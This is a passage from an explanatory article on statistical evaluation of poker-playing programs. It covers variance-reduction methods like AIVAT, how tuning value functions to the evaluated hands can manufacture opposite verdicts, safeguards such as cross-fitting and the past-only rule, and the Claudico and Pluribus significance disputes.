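Without Pluribus's strategy, the hands contain little evidence about any player. Pluribus's raw result of −70 mbb/h is only 0.8 standard errors from zero. For the professionals, Brown and Sandholm made a modest correction for the private cards, using values from the strategy that Pluribus had learned through self-play before the match. The professional who played the most hands came out 141.8 mbb/h ahead with a standard error of 85.8, a t-statistic of 1.7, and no other professional's was further from zero. Brown and Sandholm warn that these figures support no meaningful conclusion about any individual.

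### Two ways of tuning the values

Brown and Sandholm kept Pluribus's code private because people play poker for money, so Kim and Sandholm could correct only for luck in the cards. This made their version of AIVAT the same as MIVAT.

A value function is normally a formula or a trained network, so similar situations get similar values. Kim and Sandholm instead gave each situation its own number, which could be anything. They needed numbers only for situations that arose in the 10,000 hands or could have arisen in their place. They then adjusted the numbers by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the numbers slightly in whatever way most improves a chosen measure.

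The first experiment used the sample variance of the corrected scores as its measure. White and Bowling minimise the same quantity to train MIVAT, but they trained their six-player value function on 200,000 hands and tested it on 20,000 others, whereas Kim and Sandholm scored the same hands they had trained on. The problem has an exact least-squares solution, but the table of coefficients was too large for Kim and Sandholm's computer memory, so they ran 250 steps of gradient descent instead.

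The second experiment used a player's t-statistic as the measure. The procedure ran twice for each player, once to lower the t-statistic and once to raise it, which produced 28 different sets of values. Each run took ten steps. The table shows Pluribus and four of the 13 professionals.

| Player | Win rate after minimising variance (mbb/h) | Standard error | t-statistic pushed down | t-statistic pushed up |
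|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | 2,062 | 25 | −95.05 | +92.90 |
| MrOrange | 2,053 | 29 | −95.29 | +89.61 |
| Joe | 2,064 | 64 | −44.57 | +42.29 |
| ORen | 2,034 | 90 | −20.38 | +20.81 |
| Gogo | 2,006 | 113 | −22.70 | +19.62 |

After the first experiment, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/h, though poker players consider even 100 mbb/h immense. Poker is also zero-sum, so the players' wins and losses must cancel out. If six players each won about 2,050 mbb/h, they would together gain about 12 big blinds a hand that no one had lost.

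The figure of 2,000 is as arbitrary as the +5 in the four-hand game. The value the poker scores settled on presumably depended on where the descent started and the path it took. *Neural Control Variates for Variance Reduction* (2018) describes the same failure in ordinary simulation. A flexible correction fitted to a few samples can memorise them, returning the negative of each recorded result plus a constant, so that the corrected results all equal that constant.

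The standard errors also give readers no reason to trust one result more than the other. For Pluribus, Kim and Sandholm's standard error was 25 mbb/h, the same as in Brown and Sandholm's genuine AIVAT result, even though Brown and Sandholm had the program's strategy to work with and Kim and Sandholm did not. An expert, however, might find so small an error suspicious for a method that corrects only for the cards.

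The second experiment reached opposite conclusions from the same hands. Pluribus lost with a t-statistic of −95.05 and won with one of +92.90, and both p-values have more than 1,300 zeros after the decimal point. The weakest of the 28 results, Gogo's win, still had a p-value below 10⁻⁶³.

Kim and Sandholm do not conclude that AIVAT is biased or that Pluribus's victory was doubtful. They chose its hands as a convenient public dataset. The experiments measure how far tuning can go, and give no indication of how often anyone does it; the two researchers know of no published case. (The other half of the paper proposes giving less weight to hands whose values are uncertain.)

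### Checking the average correction

A reader who has only the published averages can test whether the analyst tuned the value function to the results. Subtracting the raw average from the corrected average gives the average correction, which should lie within a few standard errors of zero if the analyst fixed the value function in advance. Kim and Sandholm do not run this check, but their figures are enough to do it.

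For Pluribus in the first experiment, the average correction is

2,062 − (−70) = 2,132 mbb/h

which is about 24 times the raw standard error of 88. Strictly, the comparison should use the standard error of the average correction itself. That figure is not in the paper, but it cannot exceed the sum of the raw and corrected standard errors, which is 88 + 25 = 113. The average correction is therefore more than 18 of its own standard errors from zero, and luck does not explain a gap of that size. Brown and Sandholm's result passes easily, since 48 − (−70) = 118, or 1.3 raw standard errors. The second experiment can't be checked this way, because the paper gives its t-statistics without the win rates.

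An analyst who expects the check can get round it by picking a target within two raw standard errors of −70, a range of −246 to +106. If the target is +100, the analyst minimises the distance of the scores from +100 instead of from their own average. If the hands meet the conditions for reaching any list of scores, the analyst can make every score equal +100. The average correction is then 170, so the result passes. A target of −240 would also pass.

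| Result for Pluribus | Corrected win rate (mbb/h) | Standard error | Average correction | In raw standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Sandholm's AIVAT | +48 | 25 | +118 | 1.3 |
| Kim and Sandholm, variance minimised | +2,062 | 25 | +2,132 | 24.2 |
| Hypothetical, tuned to a win | +100 | 0 | +170 | 1.9 |
| Hypothetical, tuned to a loss | −240 | 0 | −170 | −1.9 |

The last two rows come from arithmetic, not from a run on the actual hands. A standard error of exactly zero would look odd, but the analyst could avoid that by leaving some spread in the scores. A win of 100 with a standard error of 25 still has a t-statistic of 4 and looks much like an honest AIVAT result.

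A stricter version of the check would not solve this. When every corrected score is +100, each correction equals 100 minus the hand's payoff, so testing whether the corrections average zero is the same as testing whether the payoffs average 100. The raw results are too noisy to show whether they do. The check can expose a tuned verdict only if the raw results already contradict it. Checking each day of the match separately works even less well, because a single day's results are noisier.

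Even this limited check requires the raw results. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators release the corrected score of every hand, and the raw score where available. With both, a reader can calculate the standard error of the average correction exactly. With only the corrected scores, a reader can recompute a claim of significance but can't tell how the analyst produced the scores. Li and colleagues treat detecting a faulty or manipulated correction as a separate auditing task.

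### Value functions with few free numbers

Published value functions usually calculate each situation's value from a set of features, rather than giving every situation its own number. White and Bowling used six features for six-player poker, based on the strength of each player's hand and the number of players who haven't folded. The analyst sets a weight for each feature, and the weights determine all the values.

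With so few weights, minimising the variance no longer leaves the win rate arbitrary. It was arbitrary in the first experiment because the values could be changed to raise every recorded hand's score by the same amount, which moves the average without affecting the spread. Kim and Sandholm prove that a weighted formula has a single set of variance-minimising weights unless the hands' feature totals all lie on one hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a flat plane. In that case, some change to the weights would shift every hand's score equally. This is easy to arrange with more weights than hands, but with six weights and thousands of varied hands, it would take a redundant feature or an extraordinary coincidence.

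Estimating a few weights from the hands being scored usually adds only a slight bias, as with a single control variate. According to *A Control Variate Approach for Improving Efficiency of Ensemble Monte Carlo* (2008), this bias shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows, so running separate simulations to estimate the weights isn't worthwhile. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) also calls the bias "often small", and notes that splitting the sample removes it. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, estimated weights give the same variance in large samples as the best possible weights.

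These reassurances weaken as the number of weights grows. *CV4Quantum* (2025), which applies control variates to errors in quantum computing, explains that adding a control never raises the lowest attainable variance. But the analyst has to estimate the control's weight from limited data, and poorly estimated weights make the result worse. The number of controls should therefore depend on the amount of data. Kim and Sandholm similarly criticize White and Bowling's method for having no penalty on extreme weights, which means it can fit chance patterns in its training hands.

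All of this assumes that the analyst is minimising variance. An analyst who tunes six weights to the t-statistic can still reach opposite conclusions from the same hands. As in the ten-hand coin game, very large weights leave the corrected scores measuring little except luck. The analyst can choose the weights so that this luck looks as favourable as possible, and reversing their signs makes it look equally unfavourable. For a long match, Hotelling's result gives the square of the largest t-statistic obtainable from luck alone a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. A one-sided test at 5 per cent requires a t-statistic of 1.645, and the chance of exceeding that is

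P(χ²₆ > 1.645²) ≈ 0.84

So in about 84 per cent of matches, an analyst with six weights to choose could report both a significant win and a significant loss for the same player, however good the player was. The t-statistics would typically be a little over 2. A handful of free values is enough to produce contradictory results at the usual significance threshold, though Kim and Sandholm needed a huge number to reach t-statistics of 95.

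### Requiring zero-sum or plausible values

Kim and Sandholm did not require the players' values to add up to zero. White and Bowling show how to impose this requirement on a weighted formula by setting the last player's weights to minus the sum of everyone else's and fitting the remaining weights together. The corrected scores in each hand then sum to zero, so 14 simultaneous winners become impossible.

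The requirement does little to protect a verdict on a single agent. An analyst can invent any value for Pluribus in some situation and give each of the five opponents minus one fifth of it. The six values then add up to zero, and Pluribus's score is unchanged. The requirement is even weaker in a two-player game, because the opponent's value is the negative of the agent's.

Limiting values to possible results does not help much either. A player who starts a hand with 100 big blinds can lose no more than 100 and win no more than 500 against five opponents with the same stack. The analyst can still make every score +100 mbb/h by valuing each recorded deal at the hand's actual result minus a tenth of a big blind, and every other deal at zero. Nearly all of those values lie within the limits because the results do.

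A stricter rule would require every value to stay close to that of a trusted value function. Li and colleagues prove that if two value functions never differ by more than Δ, the corrected scores they give a hand differ by at most 2KΔ, where K is the largest number of corrections in a hand. They use this to show that small errors in the values reduce precision only slightly. The same bound limits how far someone tuning the value function under this rule could move a hand's score.

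Suppose the rule allows a difference of a tenth of a big blind, or 100 mbb. The analyst raises the value of every recorded deal of private cards by 100 mbb and lowers the value of every other possible deal by as much. Six players can be dealt cards in so many ways that the recorded deals are a negligible share of the total. The average value over all deals therefore falls by 100 mbb, while the value of each recorded deal rises by 100, so every hand's correction drops by 200. Because the drop is the same for every hand, the standard error does not change.

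Applying this to Brown and Sandholm's result would turn a win of 48 mbb/h into a loss of 152, with the standard error still 25 and a t-statistic of about −6. The average correction would be −152 − (−70) = −82, which is less than one raw standard error from zero, so the tuned result would also pass the earlier check.

A rule that similar cards must have similar values would block this trick, because the analyst could no longer single out the deals that occurred. But the analyst could still tune any weights in the formula. Detecting such tuning requires evidence about how the analyst arrived at the values. For a value function that stays fixed during the evaluation, Li and colleagues ask evaluators to report which data trained it and to confirm that the data included none of the evaluation hands.

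## Ways to learn a value function from data without biasing the result

The proof of unbiasedness requires only that the analyst not use a hand to choose that hand's own correction. The analyst can therefore learn the values for one hand from any other hands, including others in the same match. Finishing the value function before the match starts also prevents the analyst from fitting it to the results, but it leaves out the hands of the match, which are often the best evidence of how these particular players behave.

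To see why, we can pick one hand and hold all the others fixed. A value function learned only from the others is then a fixed list of guesses, so the correction for this hand averages zero, as it did for Ann's strong, middling and weak deals. Because this holds for every possible set of other hands, it also holds on average over all of them. The argument assumes that the other hands give no information about the cards in this one, and some ways of dividing up a match break that assumption.

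### Training on other matches

White and Bowling used two collections of two-player limit hold'em hands, one from programs playing each other in a 2008 competition and one from a strong program playing people of mixed ability. In each experiment they fitted a value function to 450,000 hands and tested it on 50,000 others.

They also tested each function on hands from a different kind of match than the one it was trained on. On hands between the program and people, the function trained on hands of that kind reduced the standard deviation to 38 per cent of the raw figure, and the function trained on hands between programs reduced it to 40 per cent. On hands between programs, the function trained on those hands reduced it to 44 per cent and the other function to 45 per cent. Training on different players therefore reduced precision only slightly, though both functions used DIVAT's hand-made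 value as an input, which probably made them more alike.

If the agent is a program, the analyst can instead use the values it learned by playing against itself, as Burch and colleagues did. An overestimate in these values does not favour the agent, even though, as Kim and Sandholm note, the agent may have used the same values to play the hands under evaluation. The overestimate raises both the value of the actual deal and the average over possible deals, and the two effects cancel on average, as they did for the absurd guesses in Ann's game.

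AIVAT also relies on the agent's stated action probabilities, and errors in those probabilities do bias the result. Suppose a program's makers report that it bluffs 20 per cent of the time in some situation, but it really bluffs 30 per cent of the time, and the value function assigns a bluff a value one big blind below the alternative. The correction then averages 0.1 big blinds in the program's favour whenever the situation arises. More training data would not remove this bias. Li and colleagues have the evaluator record the agent's probabilities before each action that it will correct for.

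Splitting one collection of hands into training and test sets can also bias the result if the collection contains duplicate deals. Some poker competitions, like duplicate bridge, deal the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped. If one copy of a deal is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the analyst fits the value function to the same cards it will later correct for. Both copies therefore have to go in the same set.

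### Cross-fitting

Often there are no suitable outside hands. In the second half of their paper, Kim and Sandholm wanted a genuine value function for six-player no-limit hold'em and used only the 10,000 Pluribus hands to learn one. They used *cross-fitting*, which they call by its machine-learning name, k-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the hands into ten groups, called folds, of 1,000 hands each.
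2. Set one fold aside and fit a value function to hands from the other nine.
3. Use that function to correct the hands in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then average all 10,000 corrected scores.

Every hand counts in the final average, but no hand influences its own correction. Kim and Sandholm's main model was Gaussian process regression, which predicts a situation's value from similar situations and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It is slow to fit, so they trained it on a sample of only 1,000 hands in each round. With equal weight on every hand, Pluribus's result was −25 mbb/h with a standard error of 99. The raw result had a standard error of 88, so the learned values added more noise than they removed. But the result was far from the win of 2,062 mbb/h that came from fitting and scoring the same hands.

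Statisticians have used cross-fitting for decades. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) traces it to theoretical work in the 1980s and calls the error it prevents "double-dipping". An alternative is to learn from half the data and estimate from the other half, but then only half the data contributes to the estimate. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) recovers the lost precision by repeating the process with the halves swapped and averaging the two estimates.

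They also show that a small amount of double-dipping can ruin an estimate. In an artificial example, their prediction for each observation is perfect except that it includes a small fraction of that observation's own random error. The fraction shrinks as the sample grows, so the prediction becomes excellent. But the included error pushes the final estimate in the same direction at every observation, so averaging does not remove the bias. Because the fraction shrinks slightly more slowly than the standard error, the bias grows without limit relative to the standard error. In their simulation, cross-fitting with two folds removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) warns that overfitting bias "may easily occur" without the data scientist noticing.

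In poker, a cross-fitted average is exactly unbiased if the hands are independent, because analysts know the probability of each deal. Economists' cross-fitted estimates are usually only approximately unbiased, because they have to estimate how likely each person was to receive a treatment.

Its standard error is less certain, because the corrected scores are no longer independent. Two hands of the earlier coin game show this. The analyst values a high deal at θ and a low deal at −θ, and sets θ for each hand from the other one. θ is the other hand's payoff if that hand's deal was high, and minus that payoff if it was low. If the payoffs are a and b and the two deals match, the corrected scores are a − b and b − a. If the deals differ, both scores are a + b. The average score is therefore 0 half the time and a + b the other half. When the payoffs don't depend on the deals, that gives the right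 long-run average of (a + b)/2. But the two scores are always either equal or exact opposites, and the usual formula for the standard error assumes they are independent.

If hands are independent, the scores of two hands can be correlated only if each hand was used to choose the other's correction. In Kim and Sandholm's arrangement, this can happen with any two hands from different folds. The correlation is usually slight because each hand is a tiny part of the training data. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the estimates from swapped halves as "approximately independent". The approximation is worse for a very flexible value function, because single hands influence it more.

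Cross-fitting also has to cover every choice that uses the data. An analyst who compares several sets of features on all 10,000 hands, keeps the one with the best result, and cross-fits only the weights can still bias the result. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) measures this kind of mistake in a related problem, where analysts use past data to judge a rule for choosing who receives a limited treatment. In six simulated settings with known answers, the ordinary estimate was too optimistic. Cross-fitting only the supporting models increased the bias by 16 to 27 per cent. Choosing the rule on separate data as well reduced the bias by 58 to 82 per cent.

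Learning values from later hands can also bias the result if players adapt to each other during a match. Suppose a professional loses a huge pot to an unlucky card and plays recklessly for the next hour. That card has affected the later hands, so if the analyst uses them to learn the values for the earlier hand, that hand's result has influenced its own correction. The Pluribus match could have had this problem, since the professionals could study one another. Splitting the hands into random folds does not prevent it, because the analyst still uses later hands to correct earlier ones.

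### The past-only rule

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by learning only from earlier hands. Under their *past-only rule*, the value function for hand t, v_t, can depend on hands 1 to t − 1 but not on hand t or later ones. The analyst can update the values after every hand. Li and colleagues designed the rule for matches that an evaluator monitors as they run, but it also works for matches of fixed length.

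Let C_t be the total correction for hand t, and let F_{t−1} stand for everything the analyst knew before that hand. This includes the full record of earlier hands, any random choices made in training, and any other information that helped choose the value function. Li and colleagues prove that

E[C_t | F_{t−1}] = 0

which means that the correction averages zero whatever happened earlier in the match.

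The reasoning is the same as for a value function fixed before the match. Because v_t is fixed before hand t starts, each correction term in that hand averages zero, and so does their sum.

The analyst must also decide whether to correct for an event before seeing how it turns out. This rules out an easy abuse. Suppose the analyst uses the sensible guesses for Ann's game but skips the correction of −2.7 big blinds whenever she gets a strong hand. The average correction, now from middling and weak hands only, becomes

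0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.54

or 540 mbb/h in her favour, even with a value function fixed years earlier.

The rule has two advantages over cross-fitting. First, players can adapt during the match without biasing the corrections, because the analyst fixes the values used to correct each hand before that hand begins. If the players' skill changes, the average score describes the match as a whole, not any one stage. Second, if the agents play the same way throughout, the corrected scores are uncorrelated, because no two hands are used to correct each other.

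The disadvantage is that the analyst has little data for correcting the early hands. Li and colleagues measured the effect in Leduc hold'em, using 100 simulated matches of 8,192 hands between a nearly optimal program and a weaker one. The frozen value function assumed that the opponent chose its actions at random. The past-only version also began without knowledge of the opponent, but it counted the opponent's actions and updated the values each time the number of hands doubled. An ideal version used the opponent's true strategy from the start.

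| Value function | Standard deviation of a hand (chips) |
|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 3.97 |
| Frozen, with the wrong opponent | 1.80 |
| Past-only | 1.49 |
| Ideal | 1.40 |

Learning during the match closed 78.6 per cent of the gap in variance between the frozen and ideal functions, and 77.1 per cent when the two programs swapped strategies. In a third test the opponent actually played at random, so the frozen function was already ideal. Li and colleagues expect learning to be slowest in situations players rarely reach. Some situations in Leduc are about a hundred times less likely than others, and no-limit hold'em has vastly more situations, so these figures may not apply to a full poker match.

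An analyst can also break the rule while appearing to follow it, by replaying the hands in order under 20 different learning methods after the match and publishing only the best result. Each version of v_t would depend only on earlier hands, but the choice of method would depend on all of them. Li and colleagues therefore apply the rule to every training, tuning and model-selection choice that affects a hand. They ask evaluators to record when each update happened and to save enough of the value function's state for someone else to check it.

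### Giving uncertain hands less weight

A value function is more reliable in some situations than in others. Kim and Sandholm use this to decide how much each hand should count. Because a hand's corrected score is linear in the values, an analyst who knows how uncertain the values are can calculate the uncertainty they add to the score. If the errors in the values are uncorrelated, it is

Var(v̂) = Σ c² Var(V(h))

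where v̂ is the corrected score, V(h) is the guessed value of situation h, and c is its known coefficient. Inverse-variance weighting gives the hand a weight w of 1/Var(v̂), so hands with uncertain values count for less.

Kim and Sandholm tried this on Pluribus's hands with the Gaussian process and two kinds of Bayesian linear regression (Bayesian ridge and automatic relevance determination). All figures in the table are in mbb/h.

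| Model | Win rate, equal weights | Standard error | Win rate, inverse-variance weights | Standard error | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | −25 | 99 | −22 | 75 | 3 |
| Bayesian ridge | −80 | 83 | 0 | 74 | 80 |
| Automatic relevance determination | −80 | 83 | 0 | 74 | 80 |

For the Gaussian process, the standard error was 75, compared with 88 for the raw score, which corresponds to needing about 27 per cent fewer hands. The reduction is 43 per cent when measured against a correction with a standard error of 99, but that correction had made the raw score noisier.

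The weights can bias the result. Kim and Sandholm show that in a long match the bias is approximately

Cov(w, v̂) / E[w]

so the weighted average is too high if hands with high scores tend to get large weights. Imagine an agent that wins 1 big blind in 90 per cent of its hands and loses 9 in the rest. Its true average is zero. If the values are less certain in big pots, and the analyst gives those hands a quarter of the weight of the others, the weighted average is

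(0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 9) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.73

The agent appears to win 730 mbb/h. Cross-fitting would not help, because the weight depends on how the hand itself went.

Kim and Sandholm argue that their own estimator is nevertheless unbiased. In all three models, the reported uncertainty of a value depends on the features of the situation, not on the payoffs in the training data. They conclude that, under the models' Gaussian assumptions, the output and its uncertainty have zero covariance.

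This does not settle the matter, because the covariance in the formula is between a hand's weight and its score, and both depend on how the hand went. The models' features include the pot size, and most of the others are multiplied by it. Hands with large pots therefore probably have more uncertain values and smaller weights, and they also produce the largest wins and losses, a link that the Gaussian assumptions do not remove.

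The results for the two regression models also count against the claim. The weights moved Pluribus from −80 to 0, and the estimated bias was 80. That estimate is not independent evidence, because calculating it from the sample covariance and mean always gives the weighted average minus the unweighted one. Kim and Sandholm notice that subtracting the estimated bias roughly recovers the equal-weight result. The gap of 80 includes chance as well as bias, and with standard errors of 83 and 74 it might be mostly chance. For the same reason, the gap of 3 does not prove that the Gaussian process version is unbiased.

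Kim and Sandholm suggest that the method is still useful if the estimated bias is much smaller than the reduction in the standard error. The Gaussian process meets this condition, with a bias of 3 and a reduction of 24, but the regression models clearly don't, with a bias of 80 and a reduction of 9. They add that it is unclear how a player could manipulate the weights, since the player would have to predict which situations are uncertain under the evaluator's model. But a player whose style wins many small pots and loses a few large ones could benefit without trying to.

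An analyst can safely use unequal weights if they don't depend on the hands played. Under the past-only rule, for instance, later corrections should be more accurate, so the analyst could announce before the match that later hands will count for more. The weighted average remains unbiased if the agents play the same way throughout, because every hand then has the same expected score.

### Adjustment in clinical trials and online experiments

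Randomised experiments have the same problem. Patients who were healthier at the start of a drug trial tend to do better whichever treatment they get, and by chance one group may have more of them. *Covariate adjustment* corrects for such differences using facts recorded before treatment, such as age or disease stage.

Spiess (2017), in *Optimal Estimation when Researcher and Social Preferences are Misaligned*, gives an example with a single worker who would earn $1,190 if offered job training and $1,080 if not, so the true effect is $110. A fair coin decides whether the worker gets the offer. One unbiased estimate is twice the worker's earnings, made negative if the worker didn't get the offer. This gives either $2,380 or −$2,160, which averages $110 but has a standard error of $2,270. If the researcher guesses from other workers' records that this worker would earn about $1,100, and subtracts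 that from the earnings before doubling, the estimate is either $180 or $40. This still averages $110, but the standard error is only $70.

The guess can be wrong without causing bias, as long as it does not depend on the worker's own earnings or coin toss. Spiess also proves the converse, that when the probability of treatment is known, every unbiased estimator of the average effect in the sample can be written with adjustments that use only other people's data.

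The details depend on how the experimenters assign the treatment. If they treat exactly 50 of 100 people, anyone who knows the assignments of 99 can work out the last person's. Spiess shows that the researcher must then leave out two people at a time. Poker hands dealt in duplicate need similar care, since one copy reveals the cards in the other.

Spiess describes two kinds of plan that follow the rule and still allow a search for good adjustments. In the first, the researcher commits in advance to an algorithm that learns each person's adjustment from other people's data. In the second, the researcher commits only to a split of the data and gives each part to a different colleague, who may try anything on that part and returns a prediction function for use on the rest. To evaluate poker agents the second way, two analysts could each take half of the hands and produce a value function for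 the other half, as long as neither sees the other's half before handing over the function.

The US Food and Drug Administration takes a simpler approach in *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), a non-binding guidance document that does not cover machine learning. It recommends that companies specify the detailed adjustment procedure before anyone unblinds the comparative data. They can choose covariates from the scientific literature or from earlier studies, such as a smaller trial of the same drug. A company that wants to select covariates using the trial's own data, or to use many relative to the number of patients, should discuss the plan with the agency.

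Under the FDA's standard method of adjustment, companies choose the covariates in advance but can estimate the coefficients by regression on the trial's own patients. This is a mild form of double-dipping. The FDA accepts it because it has little effect on bias or false positives when there are few covariates, and considers the method valid even if the regression describes the disease poorly. Poker analysts who fit a few weights to reduce variance are in a similar position.

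Analysts can bias an estimated effect through their choice of adjustment even when the outcomes are hidden from them. In *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping*, Fisher (2020) studied analysts who see each person's covariates and treatment but not the outcomes. If they know roughly how the covariates predict the outcome, they can work out which adjustment will exaggerate the effect. Fisher proves that in many situations the bias they can produce is of the same order of magnitude as it would be with full access to the outcomes.

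Poker offers even less protection, because an analyst who has seen the cards can calculate the average correction exactly without seeing the winnings. So Kim and Sandholm's advice to fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data must apply to the cards as well as the payoffs.

Companies that test changes to a website often use a method called CUPED, short for controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data. It is a control variate in which w is the user's behaviour before the test, such as how much they spent in the previous month. The change to the website cannot have affected that spending, and random assignment gives both groups the same expected value of w. Analysts usually estimate the coefficient from the test's own data, which does little harm when there is one coefficient and many thousands of users.

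Splitting the data can also help a company choose between methods of analysis. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) applies a method to one part of each experiment's data and compares the result with an estimate from the rest. Noise in that second estimate inflates the method's measured squared error. If the noise is normally distributed with a known variance, the analyst can subtract that variance to get an unbiased measure of the squared error. This measures the method's performance on only part of the data, so it may understate how well a method that needs a large sample would perform on all of it.

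### The choices that remain

Even if no hand is used to train the value function that corrects it, the analyst still has many choices to make. Cross-fitting requires choosing the number of folds and the random seed that assigns hands to them. Kim and Sandholm also had to choose 1,000 training hands at random for their Gaussian process. The past-only rule needs no folds, but the analyst has to pick a starting value function and a schedule for updating it. Both methods also require choosing the features and the type of model.

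These decisions can change the result considerably. With equal weights on the same Pluribus hands, the Gaussian process gave −25 mbb/h, the two regression models gave −80, and White and Bowling's linear method gave −98. All four results are within about 1.2 standard errors of zero, so we can't conclude from any of them that Pluribus won or lost. But they differ by up to 73 mbb/h, which would be a sizable win rate.

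Seeds are the easiest choice to abuse because no seed is more defensible than another. An analyst could run the cross-fitting 20 times and report the most favourable result, and each run would be valid. Averaging over many seeds makes it pointless to search for a lucky one. Features and model types differ in quality, so the analyst has good reason to compare them. The analyst can do this safely by comparing them on outside hands, or afresh within each round of cross-fitting using only the training folds, and by judging them on how much they reduce the variance rather than by which agent they favour.

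## Choosing the significance test and the moment to stop

Even with an unbiased estimate, an analyst must still choose a significance test and decide when to stop collecting results. The test sets how far the estimate must be from zero before the analyst declares a winner. In a close match, either choice can change the verdict, even if the value function stays the same.

### The Claudico dispute

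In 2015, four professionals each played 20,000 hands against the poker program Claudico. AIVAT did not exist yet, so the organisers reduced the effect of luck with duplicate deals, in which two professionals in separate rooms played the same hands against the program with the cards reversed. Over the 80,000 hands, the professionals together won 732,713 chips, or 92 mbb/h.

Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University organised the match and had led the team that built the program, Claudico. The official announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), described the result as a "statistical tie", which Sandholm considered a tremendous achievement for Claudico. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, told the Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015) that he didn't think the researchers would have called it a tie if they had been ahead.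 Ganzfried (2015), one of the program's makers, called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans" in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, significant at the 90 per cent level but not at 95.

Some of the arguments had little to do with statistical significance. Sandholm pointed out that the lead was less than half a per cent of the 170 million chips bet (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). But a casino that kept half a per cent of every bet would be sure to profit in the long run. The total bet doesn't measure luck, so the lead has to be compared with its standard error. On the other side, the Los Angeles Times noted that the professionals had come out ahead on nine of 13 full days. That is weak evidence too, since a fair coin gives at least nine heads in 13 tosses about 13 per cent of the time.

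Ganzfried does not say which test produced the two significance levels. If the test was two-sided, as is usual, the t-statistic was between 1.645 and 1.96 and the standard error between 47 and 56 mbb/h. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the professionals' edge would then have run from zero or slightly below it to at least 183 mbb/h. Sandholm, quoted in CBS News' *World's Top Poker Players Prevail Over CMU's Computer*, was therefore right that "we cannot conclude for sure that the humans are better". But "tie" suggests that the two sides were about equal, and the match gave no good evidence of that either.

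The organisers had settled part of the evaluator in advance. On the opening day, *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Walters and Watts, 2015) announced the number of hands and the duplicate format and promised a scientifically significant outcome, but gave no test or threshold. The rules already provided for a draw if the final margin was too small to be statistically meaningful, so Sandholm did not invent the idea after losing. But without a number, nobody outside the team could work out how large a lead the professionals needed. The University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine* gives an explicit margin for a 2008 match between professionals and an earlier program, in which a side had to finish 25 small bets ahead to win.

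During the Claudico match, Crowe (2015) reported in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* that the professionals led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands and that a lead of around 600,000 was considered significant, but did not say who considered it so. When the final lead of 732,713 was declared a tie, a commenter on hypnosec's post on the news site Slashdot, *Poker Pros Win Against AI, But Experts Peg Match As Statistical Draw*, compared the two reports and asked which was right.

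Both could be true. The luck in a total score grows with the square root of the number of hands, so a threshold of 600,000 chips at 42,100 hands becomes

600,000 × √(80,000 / 42,100) ≈ 827,000

at 80,000 hands. The professionals were above the threshold at the halfway point and below it at the end. If 600,000 was the usual 95 per cent threshold, their final t-statistic was about 1.74, which fits Ganzfried's account.

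The 2017 rematch produced no such dispute. Li and colleagues report that Libratus, Claudico's successor, won by 147 mbb/h over 120,000 hands, at a significance level of 99.98 per cent. The larger margin raised the significance more than the longer match did, because 50 per cent more hands reduce the standard error by only 18 per cent.

### One-tailed and two-tailed tests

A *two-tailed* test checks for a difference between two agents in either direction. At the 5 per cent level, it allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side, so the t-statistic has to be above 1.96 or below −1.96 for the difference to be significant. A *one-tailed* test checks only whether one particular agent is better. It puts the whole 5 per cent on that side, which lowers the threshold to 1.645, but it can never show that the agent is worse.

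Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test for Pluribus, which beat the professionals by 48 mbb/h with a standard error of 25 (p = 0.028). A two-tailed test doubles the p-value to about 0.056, just short of significance at the 0.05 level. The table compares this result with the Claudico match, using the standard error implied by the 600,000-chip threshold, and with a second experiment in which two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus.

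| Match | Winner's margin (mbb/h) | Standard error | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals over Claudico | 92 | 53 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Pluribus over five professionals | 48 | 25 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Five copies of Pluribus over one professional | 32 | 15 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

In the first two rows, the verdict depends on which test is chosen. The evidence was of fairly similar strength in both cases, but Carnegie Mellon called Claudico's loss a tie, while Brown and Sandholm called Pluribus's win superhuman.

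Each choice is defensible on its own. A one-tailed test is proper when a result in the other direction would lead to the same conclusion as no difference. For example, a developer deciding whether to replace a program with a new version will keep the old one whether the new one is equal or worse. Brown and Sandholm were asking whether Pluribus was profitable, and a loss would have ruled out their claim just as a draw would. Before the Claudico match, by contrast, Sandholm rated the program's chances as "a 50-50 proposition". A two-tailed test fits better there because either side might have won, and a win by either would have been news.

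The analyst has to choose the test and its direction before seeing who is ahead. If two players are equal, an analyst who waits for the result and then runs a one-tailed test in favour of the leader will declare a winner 10 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5. Readers can't tell from the p-value whether this happened. In their article, Brown and Sandholm say which test they used but not when they chose it.

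If both experiments count, the case for Pluribus doesn't depend on whether the test is one-tailed or two-tailed. The second experiment is significant under either test. Combining the two experiments' p-values, by adding the corresponding normal scores and dividing by the square root of two, gives a two-tailed p-value of about 0.004. The results against each of the two professionals in the second experiment are less secure. The one-tailed p-value was 0.033 against Darren Elias, which is significant only under the one-tailed test, and 0.107 against Chris Ferguson, which is not significant under either.

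### Stopping at a favourable moment

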